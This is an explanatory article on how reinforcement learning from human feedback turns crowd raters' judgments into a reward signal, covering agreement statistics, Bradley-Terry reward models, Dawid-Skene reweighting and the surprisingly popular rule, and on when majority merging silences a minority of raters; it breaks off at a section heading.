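# Learning Reward Signals from Crowd Ratings, and When the Majority Misrepresents Values

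## How crowd ratings become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule or a test, such as whether an answer is helpful or a joke is offensive. They pay raters (many papers say annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to judge a sample of outputs, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments for outputs nobody has judged. The reward model's scores are the reward signal, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that score highly.

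The method relies on people recognizing acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and also describe a problem with the method. A reward model gives each output one score, but raters often disagree, so their opinions have to be combined into one number. Combining ratings is ordinary statistics if the raters are all judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes, but if they want different things, it determines whose wishes the system will follow, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

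### Collecting the ratings

Somebody asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Answer A runs to 356 words and works through a list of factors to consider. Answer B takes 53 words and leaves it to the taste of the person who will wear it. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, use it to illustrate disagreement over length. Suppose that five raters read the two answers, and that three prefer A and two prefer B. (The votes are imaginary. MultiPref has four raters per pair, but five make the arithmetic easier.)

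*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer gives a model some initial training on example answers, draws both answers from that same model, and shows them to raters together. In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better answer. MultiPref's raters could also mark the preference as slight or significant, or declare a tie. The main alternative is an absolute score. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, every rater gave each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5.

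Comparisons are more common than scores, partly because they are easier to make. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. Comparisons also cancel out differences in strictness. A harsh rater who would score the necklace answers 2 and 1 and a generous one who would score them 5 and 4 both prefer the first answer. However, a comparison carries no information about absolute quality, so five raters facing two terrible answers will still pick a winner. Subtracting one score from another gives a comparison, but a comparison can't be turned back into scores. Zhang and colleagues used subtraction with HelpSteer2, counting a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

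Neither format yields ground truth like the correct answers in a mathematics dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that the instructions, the raters' cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity influence what raters choose, and that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

### Checking agreement

Developers who pay for several ratings per item usually check how often the raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same rating. It overstates the raters' reliability when one label is much more common than the others, because two people who label nearly every item harmless will agree on nearly all of them, even if they don't read the items.

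Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random, at that rater's own usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one example, two raters label 100 outputs. Both call 5 harmful and 85 fine, and they split on the other 10, each calling 5 harmful that the other calls fine. Observed agreement is 90%. Each rater has called 10 outputs harmful, so by chance alone both would say "harmful" 1% of the time and "fine" 81% of the time, for a total of 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For a developer worried about harm, this is more useful than the 90% figure, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 outputs that at least one of them called harmful. If the 90 agreements had been split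 evenly between harmful and fine, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappas from datasets with very different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averages that over items, and corrects for chance using the label rates of the whole pool. The five raters of the necklace answers form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, so agreement on that item is only 40%, despite the 3–2 majority for A.

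Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For plain labels it is 0 or 1; for scores it is often the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts much less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can also be computed when ratings are missing and raters each saw different items, as is usual in crowd data. For the 100 outputs above, Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 and alpha is 0.45, so the choice between them matters little in this simple case.

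Agreement between annotators is low on real preference data. Zhang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, weighted so that large gaps between ratings count more than small ones.

Agreement statistics can't show whether raters are right. Two raters who always fall for the same confidently stated falsehoods can still have a kappa of 1. A low kappa is also ambiguous, since carelessness, vague instructions and sincere differences of taste can all produce it. The other common check compares ratings with gold labels, which the designers or outside experts supply as correct, so it is only as reliable as those labels.

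### Merging the votes and fitting the reward model

The developer now has three votes for A and two for B with which to train a reward model. Developers commonly keep only the majority label, A, and discard the vote count. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard, and Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce split votes to a single label, treating the minority votes as noise. The alternative is to keep all five votes as separate training examples. The effect of this choice depends on how a model learns scores from comparisons.

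The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise from scores. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring option rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists will recognize this as a binary logit model of choice.

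The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the following loss over all recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y^-$ the other one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on score differences. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

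If A's score exceeds B's by $d$, the three votes for A each contribute $-\log\sigma(d)$ to this loss, and the two votes for B each contribute $-\log\sigma(-d)$. The total is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A's fitted score is therefore slightly higher than B's, and applying $\sigma$ to the gap recovers the 60–40 split.

With the majority label, the loss has only one term, $-\log\sigma(d)$, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows. It is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Training on this label is equivalent to assuming that A beats B every time. A 3–2 pair and a 5–0 pair get the same label, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them later in training.

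A real reward model shares its parameters across many thousands of pairs, so the gap for any one pair neither grows without bound nor settles at exactly 0.41. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on merged labels and on individual votes, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model trained on merged labels gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning. Training on every vote lowered this to 58%. (The measure always uses the higher-scored response, so it cannot fall below 50%, and some excess is unavoidable.) On pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the same change lowered the figure from 79% to 67%. Keeping the votes made the reward models less decisive everywhere, including where decisiveness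 was warranted, and the scores still separated contested pairs from agreed ones poorly. The worked example therefore shows what merging destroys, but not that a standard reward model will recover the split once the votes are back in.

### Optimizing against the scores

The last step changes the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model under this pressure alone could drift a long way from the one it started as, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

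$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model's probability distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. A larger $\beta$ means a lighter penalty and a harder push toward high scores. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

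$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either necklace answer, and the reward model learned the gap of 0.41 from all the votes. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A in 60% of the cases where it writes one of the two, which happens to match the vote. With $\beta = 5$ the share is 88%, and with $\beta = 10$ it is 98%, so the model almost always writes A over the short answer that two people preferred, even though their votes went into the reward model. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the scores can grow large under optimization. If the reward model instead learned a gap of 3 from a majority label, the share would already be 95% at $\beta = 1$.

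Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with a reward that stays implicit in its own output probabilities. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this leaves the merging problem where it was, because DPO contains no theory of whose preferences count. The survey is just as firm that pooling comparisons from many raters doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The score that comes out reflects an aggregation rule, which the choice of pairs, labels and loss function brings with it. (In an idealized case, Halpern and colleagues show, that rule ranks answers exactly as an old voting rule, the Borda count, would.)

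### Where human ratings still enter

Current systems also learn from AI feedback and automatically checkable rewards. In AI feedback, a language model does the rating, sometimes by applying a written list of principles. For a checkable reward, a program runs the code or compares the final answer with a known one. Both cost less than human raters, and for tasks with a right answer, the checkable reward is plainly better than an opinion.

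*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open Nemotron models, describes a long training stage in which programs compute many of the rewards. In a simulated workplace, for example, a program checks whether the databases are in the correct state after the model has sent emails and scheduled meetings. For subtler tasks in the same stage, such as following complicated instructions over several turns, another language model judges the responses. RLHF comes next, with a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 (the successor to HelpSteer2), a set of visitors' votes from LMArena (a public site for comparing chatbots), and synthetic safety data.

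Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, this reward model is generative. It is a large language model that reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrinks as its scores move away from the recorded ones. In NVIDIA's formula for the reward, they are labeled "ground-truth". This format records more information than a bare vote, but there is still one correct value per item. In the RLHF stage, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compares each answer with the next in a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover all pairs. The reward model judges each answer twice, once as the first of a pair and once as the second, which helps offset bias toward one position.

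The share of human ratings in such data varies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model, including about 50,000 from the HelpSteer datasets and some that the developers created. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage, with a data mixture similar to that of Nemotron 3 Nano. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), checkable rewards and more than ten specialized teacher models provide most of the training signal after pretraining. Human judgment enters earlier, through a reward model that picks the best of several candidate replies to use as examples in chat training.

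Anthropic still uses people as well. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that post-training aims for behavior that fits a written constitution. The card does not quantify the workers' contribution. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include data from users' feedback.

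Evaluation also uses people and AI judges, either together or in place of each other. NVIDIA modeled one of the Ultra teachers on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work assignments where the output has to satisfy a human evaluator or a proxy judge. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), from October, still trains its reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, on preference data that it describes as noisy and often produced by AI judges. Human ratings now play a smaller role wherever a test exists, but there is usually no test for tone, length, offense and refusals, which are also where raters can disagree most.

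### What the raters are there to do

Whether "A wins" misrepresents anyone's values depends on why the developer asked five people. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make their reason explicit, and distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or have the authority to decide.

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They drafted the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and favored raters who agreed with them. On this view, the correct label for the necklace pair is the one the designers would have chosen, so the two dissenting raters have no grievance of their own about being outvoted. If the designers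 like short answers, "A wins" misrepresents their values, and it would do so just as badly if all five raters had chosen A.

Some ratings concern facts. If raters are judging answers about a medication dose, a label that favors the wrong dose is wrong no matter how many of them voted for it. Merging ratings is easier to defend for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that when raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right even more often. For example, if five raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. The argument does not hold if the raters share a misconception. In that case, having someone in the pool who knows pharmacology matters more than having a large pool.

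Ratings can also be evidence of what a population thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. In that case, a 60–40 split is what the developer wants to measure. A majority label misrepresents the population by discarding the split, and even a perfect count does so if the raters are unlike the public. Coyne calls binary labels inappropriate for this purpose.

Raters with authority resemble a small legislature. Coyne would let them decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Their decision counts because they are a random or representative group, and no external standard has to confirm it. Misrepresenting values here means getting the procedure wrong, either by choosing raters to get a particular result or by overruling them when the result is unwelcome. A 3–2 majority may be legitimate because people who lose one vote can win the next, but a minority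 that loses every time has a better case against it.

It's fair to object that raters make an odd legislature, since a company hires and instructs them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organizations do create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies, but concedes that developers seldom explicitly consent to this. The examples are limited. In jury learning, a 2022 method that models individual raters, the practitioner still chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

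The raters' role also affects how to interpret an agreement statistic. If raters have a single target, either the designers' view or a fact, a high kappa is some sign that they are converging on it. If they represent a divided public, they should disagree, and a high kappa may only mean that the pool is too narrow. A developer who selects raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give those raters authority. Raters can more easily provide evidence and hold authority at once, as a trial jury does. Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one rater could judge by company policy and another by their own conscience. Coyne suggests that such mixing explains part of the low agreement in published datasets. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper is conceptual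 and doesn't test instructions on raters.

Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions and giving raters the role that suits each one, so that designers settle tone, people with relevant knowledge judge dosages, and a representative sample reports what gives offense. This would cost more, and the ratings must still be combined into one reward, so somebody must decide how much offense an accurate answer may give. Coyne leaves the weights open and notes that setting them raises the same choice of role, because they could come from designers, evidence or a body with authority.

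## The view that disagreement is mostly error

When five raters split 3–2 over the necklace answers, two of them may have made a mistake. People who rate for pay get tired, skim the second answer and misread instructions. On this view, every rating is a noisy measurement of one correct judgment, and the developer's job is to infer that judgment from the ratings. Outvoting the two raters is not unfair to them, because they were trying to reach the same judgment as the other three and got it wrong.

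According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the correct answer only has to exist independently of who votes and how the votes are combined, so the view doesn't require an objective truth about jewelry. A convention that a society has already settled would qualify, although some judgments of taste may have no correct answer. Much rating work meets this condition. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters whether replies broke particular rules, including one against offering financial advice, and for most replies that question has a correct answer. Ratings that stand in for the designers' own judgment also meet the condition. Coyne thinks a single merged label is usually enough for both facts and designers' preferences, and warns that a vote share can mislead in these cases. For example, a reward model that learns a 60–40 split on a medication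 dose has learned to treat the wrong dose as partly right.

Low agreement between raters also looks less alarming on this view. Suppose two raters pick the same answer in 73% of comparisons, about the rate OpenAI published for InstructGPT. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently and equally often, 73% agreement means each is right 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). A majority of five such raters would be right 97% of the time. Most minority votes would then be mistakes, and a developer would have little reason to keep them.

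However, the same 73% could come from a pool in which nobody makes a mistake. If 84% of the raters want one thing and 16% want the opposite on every item, two random raters will again agree 73% of the time, and the majority label will overrule the same people every time. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement in real ratings is error. We need other evidence, such as whether raters change their own answers when asked again.

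### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the jury theorem, which makes merging easier to defend for factual questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every rater has the same chance $p$ of being right. Suppose also that the raters are independent, so learning that one of them was right doesn't change the chance that the others were. If $p$ is above one half, the chance that the majority of an odd number of raters is right increases as raters are added and approaches 100%.

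A majority of five is right when three, four or all five raters are right:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With $p = 0.7$, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Eleven raters of the same quality would reach 92%, and 25 would reach 98%. Training on the majority of five instead of on individual votes would be a cheap way for a developer to cut the share of wrong labels from 30% to 16%.

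Under the same formula, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is usually wrong. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

The assumption of equal ability matters too. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the first rater alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better.

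### What independence demands

Crowd raters work alone, usually at home, and never meet, but their errors may still not be independent. *Fast Dawid-Skene*, a 2018 paper on merging labels, defends independence and correctly notes that raters who don't know each other and live far apart do not influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferring independence from this as a tempting mistake, because people who never communicate can still err together if something else affects them all, such as the same misleading evidence or a shared language and habits of thought.

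Raters always share at least one such cause, the output itself. If an answer states a falsehood in fluent and confident prose, it will fool many of them at once. Suppose that each rater is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the items and 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer is more persuasive. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, but the majority of five is now right 78% of the time instead of 84%. It is right on 97% of the ordinary items and on fewer than 1% of the misleading ones. Adding raters barely helps, because even a thousand would not raise the figure above 80%. Raters would also agree with each other slightly more often on the misleading items (82%) than on the ordinary ones (75%).

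A developer could try to satisfy the independence assumption by applying the theorem to one kind of item at a time. Among items that are all misleading in the same way, the raters' remaining errors may well be independent. But each rater is right less than half the time on those items, so the theorem now predicts that the majority will be wrong. Across all items, raters are right more than half the time, but their errors are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this tension fundamental and says that the competence and independence assumptions are almost never justified together. In a later version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, the majority in a larger group is still more likely to be right, but its accuracy rises only to a ceiling set by how often the shared circumstances favor the truth (80% in the example).

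Independence therefore requires raters who differ in what they know and how they reason, so that different things would fool them. Training reduces this independence. Common instructions, worked examples and a shared chat room help raters judge more as the designers would, but a mistake in the instructions then affects every rating.

### Estimating who is reliable

If a developer knew how often each rater was right, the best way to combine independent votes on a two-way question would be to weight each vote by the log-odds of that rater's accuracy, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This assumes that each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and that both answers are equally likely at the outset. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so two such raters can't outvote the first. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight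 of zero, because that is no better than guessing.

The difficulty is that measuring accuracy requires correct answers, and correct answers are what the developer is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medicine, where the entries in a patient's record contain errors and nobody has the true values to check them against. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video snippets that raters labeled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, lays it out in four steps:

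1. Guess the correct label for every item from the ratings. A majority vote is the usual guess.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and compute each rater's error rates.
3. Recompute the labels, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds is up.

The full version records more about a rater than one accuracy. It keeps a table, called a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(r)}_{k,\ell}$ is the chance that rater $r$ answers $\ell$ when the correct label is $k$. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose correct label is $k$, and $\ell_{ir}$ the label that rater $r$ gave to item $i$. Step 3 then computes the probability $q_i(k)$ that the correct label of item $i$ is $k$:

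$$q_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_r C^{(r)}_{k,\,\ell_{ir}}$$

Step 2 looks at the items whose correct label is probably $k$ and computes the share of them to which rater $r$ answered $\ell$:

$$C^{(r)}_{k,\ell} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(k)\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_{ir}=\ell]}{\sum_i q_i(k)}$$

Because the first formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, it assumes that their errors are independent once the correct label is fixed.

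The table is useful when raters are wrong in a consistent way. Someone who clicks the first answer every time has the same entries whichever answer is correct, so their vote cancels out of the first formula. If a strict rater calls every borderline reply harmful, their "harmful" votes contribute little, but a "fine" vote contributes a lot. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which most of the crowd are spammers and majority voting never converges on the correct labels, while the error of the Dawid-Skene method shrinks exponentially. The paper also notes that Dawid-Skene is sensitive to wrong assumptions about raters, whereas majority voting is robust to them.

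### How reweighting can silence a minority

The most important of those assumptions is that each item has one correct label. Suppose five raters carefully judge whether 20 jokes are offensive. Three of them don't mind swearing, and two do. All five agree about the ten jokes that contain no swearing. On each of the ten that contain it, the three say "fine" and the two say "offensive".

The algorithm starts from majority labels, which match the three raters' view on all 20 jokes, so it estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two raters match the majority on 10 of the 20 jokes, so their estimated accuracy is 50%, and in the version with one accuracy per rater, their log-odds weight is zero. An accuracy of exactly 100% would have an infinite weight, but adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to every rater's record gives the three a weight of 3.0 each and leaves the two at zero. The next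 round produces the same labels, so the algorithm stops.

Majority voting would also have overruled the two raters on the swearing jokes, but the reweighting affects later jokes too. Suppose the two and one of the other three find a later joke offensive. A plain vote would go 3–2 for "offensive". With the new weights, "offensive" gets 3.0 and "fine" gets 6.0, so the two lose even when another rater agrees with them. Their votes also have no weight on jokes about religion or disability, where their record is perfect.

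How much weight they lose depends on how often they disagree with the others. If they had agreed on 18 of the 20 jokes, their accuracy would have been 90% and they would have kept a good deal of weight. If they had agreed on only five, their accuracy would have been 25% and their weight −1.1, so each vote for "offensive" would have counted as evidence that the joke was fine.

The full confusion matrix softens this somewhat. Suppose that five of the ten undisputed jokes are offensive and five are fine. The two raters then call every offensive joke offensive, but also call ten of the 15 "fine" jokes offensive. An "offensive" vote from one of them therefore still carries some weight, raising the odds that the joke is offensive by a factor of 1.5. They still lose all ten disputed jokes, because the other three raters are estimated to make no errors.

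None of the ratings show that the three are right. If the algorithm had started from the two raters' labels, it would have settled on the opposite result, with the two at 100% accuracy and the three at 50%. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version that starts each rater at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, and some of those starts would lead it to the two raters' labels. A developer who tried many starts and kept the best fit would still choose the three raters' labels, because the observed votes are about a million times more probable if the two are guessing at random than if the three are. The method is more elaborate than a majority vote, but its best fit here still depends on which group is larger.

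A developer could notice that something was wrong by checking whether the low-weight raters agree with one another more than their estimated accuracy allows. These two matched on all 20 jokes, which would have a one-in-a-million chance of happening if they were answering at random. The algorithm does not use this pattern because it assumes that errors are independent. Raters who agree this much share either a standard or a misunderstanding. If the instructions allow swearing, the two misapplied them and the labels are correct. If the developer wanted to know what offends people, the method has discarded careful answers from two fifths of the pool.

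### When most raters miss the truth

When the minority knows something that the majority doesn't, Dawid-Skene may mistake the best-informed raters for the worst, because it starts from majority labels. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can find the correct answer in such cases, even from a single question. Each person answers and predicts how other people will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

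The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote is lower, so "no" wins as the surprisingly popular answer.

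For example, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both rates, and before consulting their own memory they think the two situations equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes should be 60% sure that Philadelphia is the capital and expect a "yes" vote of 78%. Someone inclined to say no should expect 66%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, below the average prediction of 73%, so the rule picks "no".

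This generally works for two-way questions if people reason this way and don't all vote correctly. The correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were false. Each person's prediction mixes the vote shares they would expect in those two cases, so predictions for the correct answer are too low on average. Weighting votes by confidence isn't a substitute. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so no formula using only votes and confidence could get both right.

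They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. In the art task, individual professionals leaned toward low prices because most art is cheap, and voting compounded the bias. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

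The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia, the one study that recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Those respondents predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, compared with 22% in the other studies, which gave the rule little information to use. They may have found the prediction too hard, since people who do tend to guess near 50–50. This result is discouraging for AI developers, whose raters often come from similar marketplaces. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) later adapted the rule to rankings, aiming to recover the true order of several options while asking each person for only part of the information.

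All of this works only if the question has a correct answer. Suppose that 60% of a large pool prefers the long necklace answer, but people had predicted 73%. The rule would select the short answer, which most people like less. In Pennsylvania, the shortfall was evidence because votes would have differed if Philadelphia had been the capital. If raters are only reporting what they like, no further fact could make the short answer better, and the shortfall shows only that people misjudged each other's tastes. Prelec and colleagues list artistic merit among the possible uses of their rule. In the art study, they asked people to give each work a thumbs up or down and to predict others' responses, but the published analysis uses only the questions about price, which have correct answers. The proof would apply to merit only if people can have evidence about merit, which many would dispute.

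### How developers chose their raters

Most developers who want to reduce error have relied on the simpler method of choosing raters carefully. One common check is the gold question, an item that the designers have already labeled and mixed in with the real work. Developers drop raters who miss too many gold questions, or discard their ratings. This resembles Dawid-Skene with weights of one and zero, except that the standard is the designers' answers rather than the majority's. In the joke example, gold questions would remove the two raters if the designers had labeled swearing as fine, or the three if they had labeled it as offensive.

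In 2020, OpenAI used human comparisons to train a model to summarize text. The researchers defined a good summary as one under 48 tokens (roughly, word fragments) that was "as good as possible, according to our judgments", so their opinion was the correct answer by definition. Raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. This is good evidence that the raters had learned the job. It also complicates the idea of a single correct answer, because the researchers who defined it disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the comparisons.

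In 2022, OpenAI screened prospective raters for InstructGPT. Coyne reports that the researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. They also scored the example answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne finds this last question out of place, since it treats raters as having knowledge of their own when their job was to reproduce the researchers' preferences.

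The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. These figures provide no evidence that screening made raters more consistent with one another. However, the comparison wasn't controlled, and screening was meant to produce agreement with the researchers, which the figures don't measure.

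Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant took the opposite approach. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, although they banned a small number whose work was very poor. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. This applies Condorcet's reasoning to a whole dataset instead of to each item. A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons can average out scattered mistakes even if only one person rates each pair. Averaging can't remove a mistake that most raters share, and it can't determine whether the remaining 37% was error at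 all. Anthropic also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which in Coyne's view diluted the raters' judgments with the researchers' own.

NVIDIA's 2025 reward model still uses "ground-truth" scores, which assume one correct value, and researchers make the same assumption when the raters are AI systems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (June 2026) uses Dawid-Skene to merge the labels that two language models gave to programmers' comments about their use of AI. Two raters are too few for the method to work from votes alone. Even with two possible labels, the shares of the four possible vote patterns give only three independent numbers, while the Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns (two error rates for each rater, and how common each label is). The researchers therefore started the algorithm from 400 gold labels by people and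 set its prior assumptions to favor accurate raters. They also assumed that the two language models err independently, which is doubtful if they learned from much of the same text.

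## The view that disagreement is information about people

In the example of the 20 jokes, the Dawid-Skene method gave two careful raters no weight because they objected to swearing and the other three didn't. Many researchers now think that on subjective questions, the spread of opinion is the thing to learn. They would keep every rater's answer, and a developer could still compute a majority label later.

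Raters often disagree even when they are careful. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) includes an example in which 100 raters read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 said that it may or may not, and one said that the second statement contradicts the first. The raters understood the relation between "electronics" and "technological advances" differently, and the sentences don't settle it, even though this looks like a task with right answers.

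An average can also hide whether raters disagree. If every rater marks two answers as a tie, the developer can use either one, because nobody minds. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the average is the same, but either choice will annoy half the users. Xu and colleagues would record the first case as shared indifference and the second as real disagreement.

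In their account, researchers who study language technology first treated variation between raters as noise, and later as a signal that could make models more robust. They go further and propose treating it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values and because chatbots now influence the decisions and political beliefs of a great many people. The difference matters because a developer who keeps minority ratings only to improve accuracy has no reason to keep them once they stop improving it.

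This is a position paper with no new experiments, and it moves quickly from the claim that human differences deserve respect to the claim that records of them do too. Someone could accept the first claim and still see a dataset as merely one means of respecting those differences. Xu and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet reliably separate real variation from error, which is a problem for their argument because a misclick has no value in itself. But most of their practical advice is sound whether variation in a dataset matters in itself or only as a means. They want developers to recruit raters as a survey firm would, with quotas for different parts of the population, and to publish each rater's answers. (NVIDIA at first released only average scores for HelpSteer2, but later added the individual ones.) Where a system has to make a single decision, they suggest following the courts,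 which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents.

### Choosing a jury

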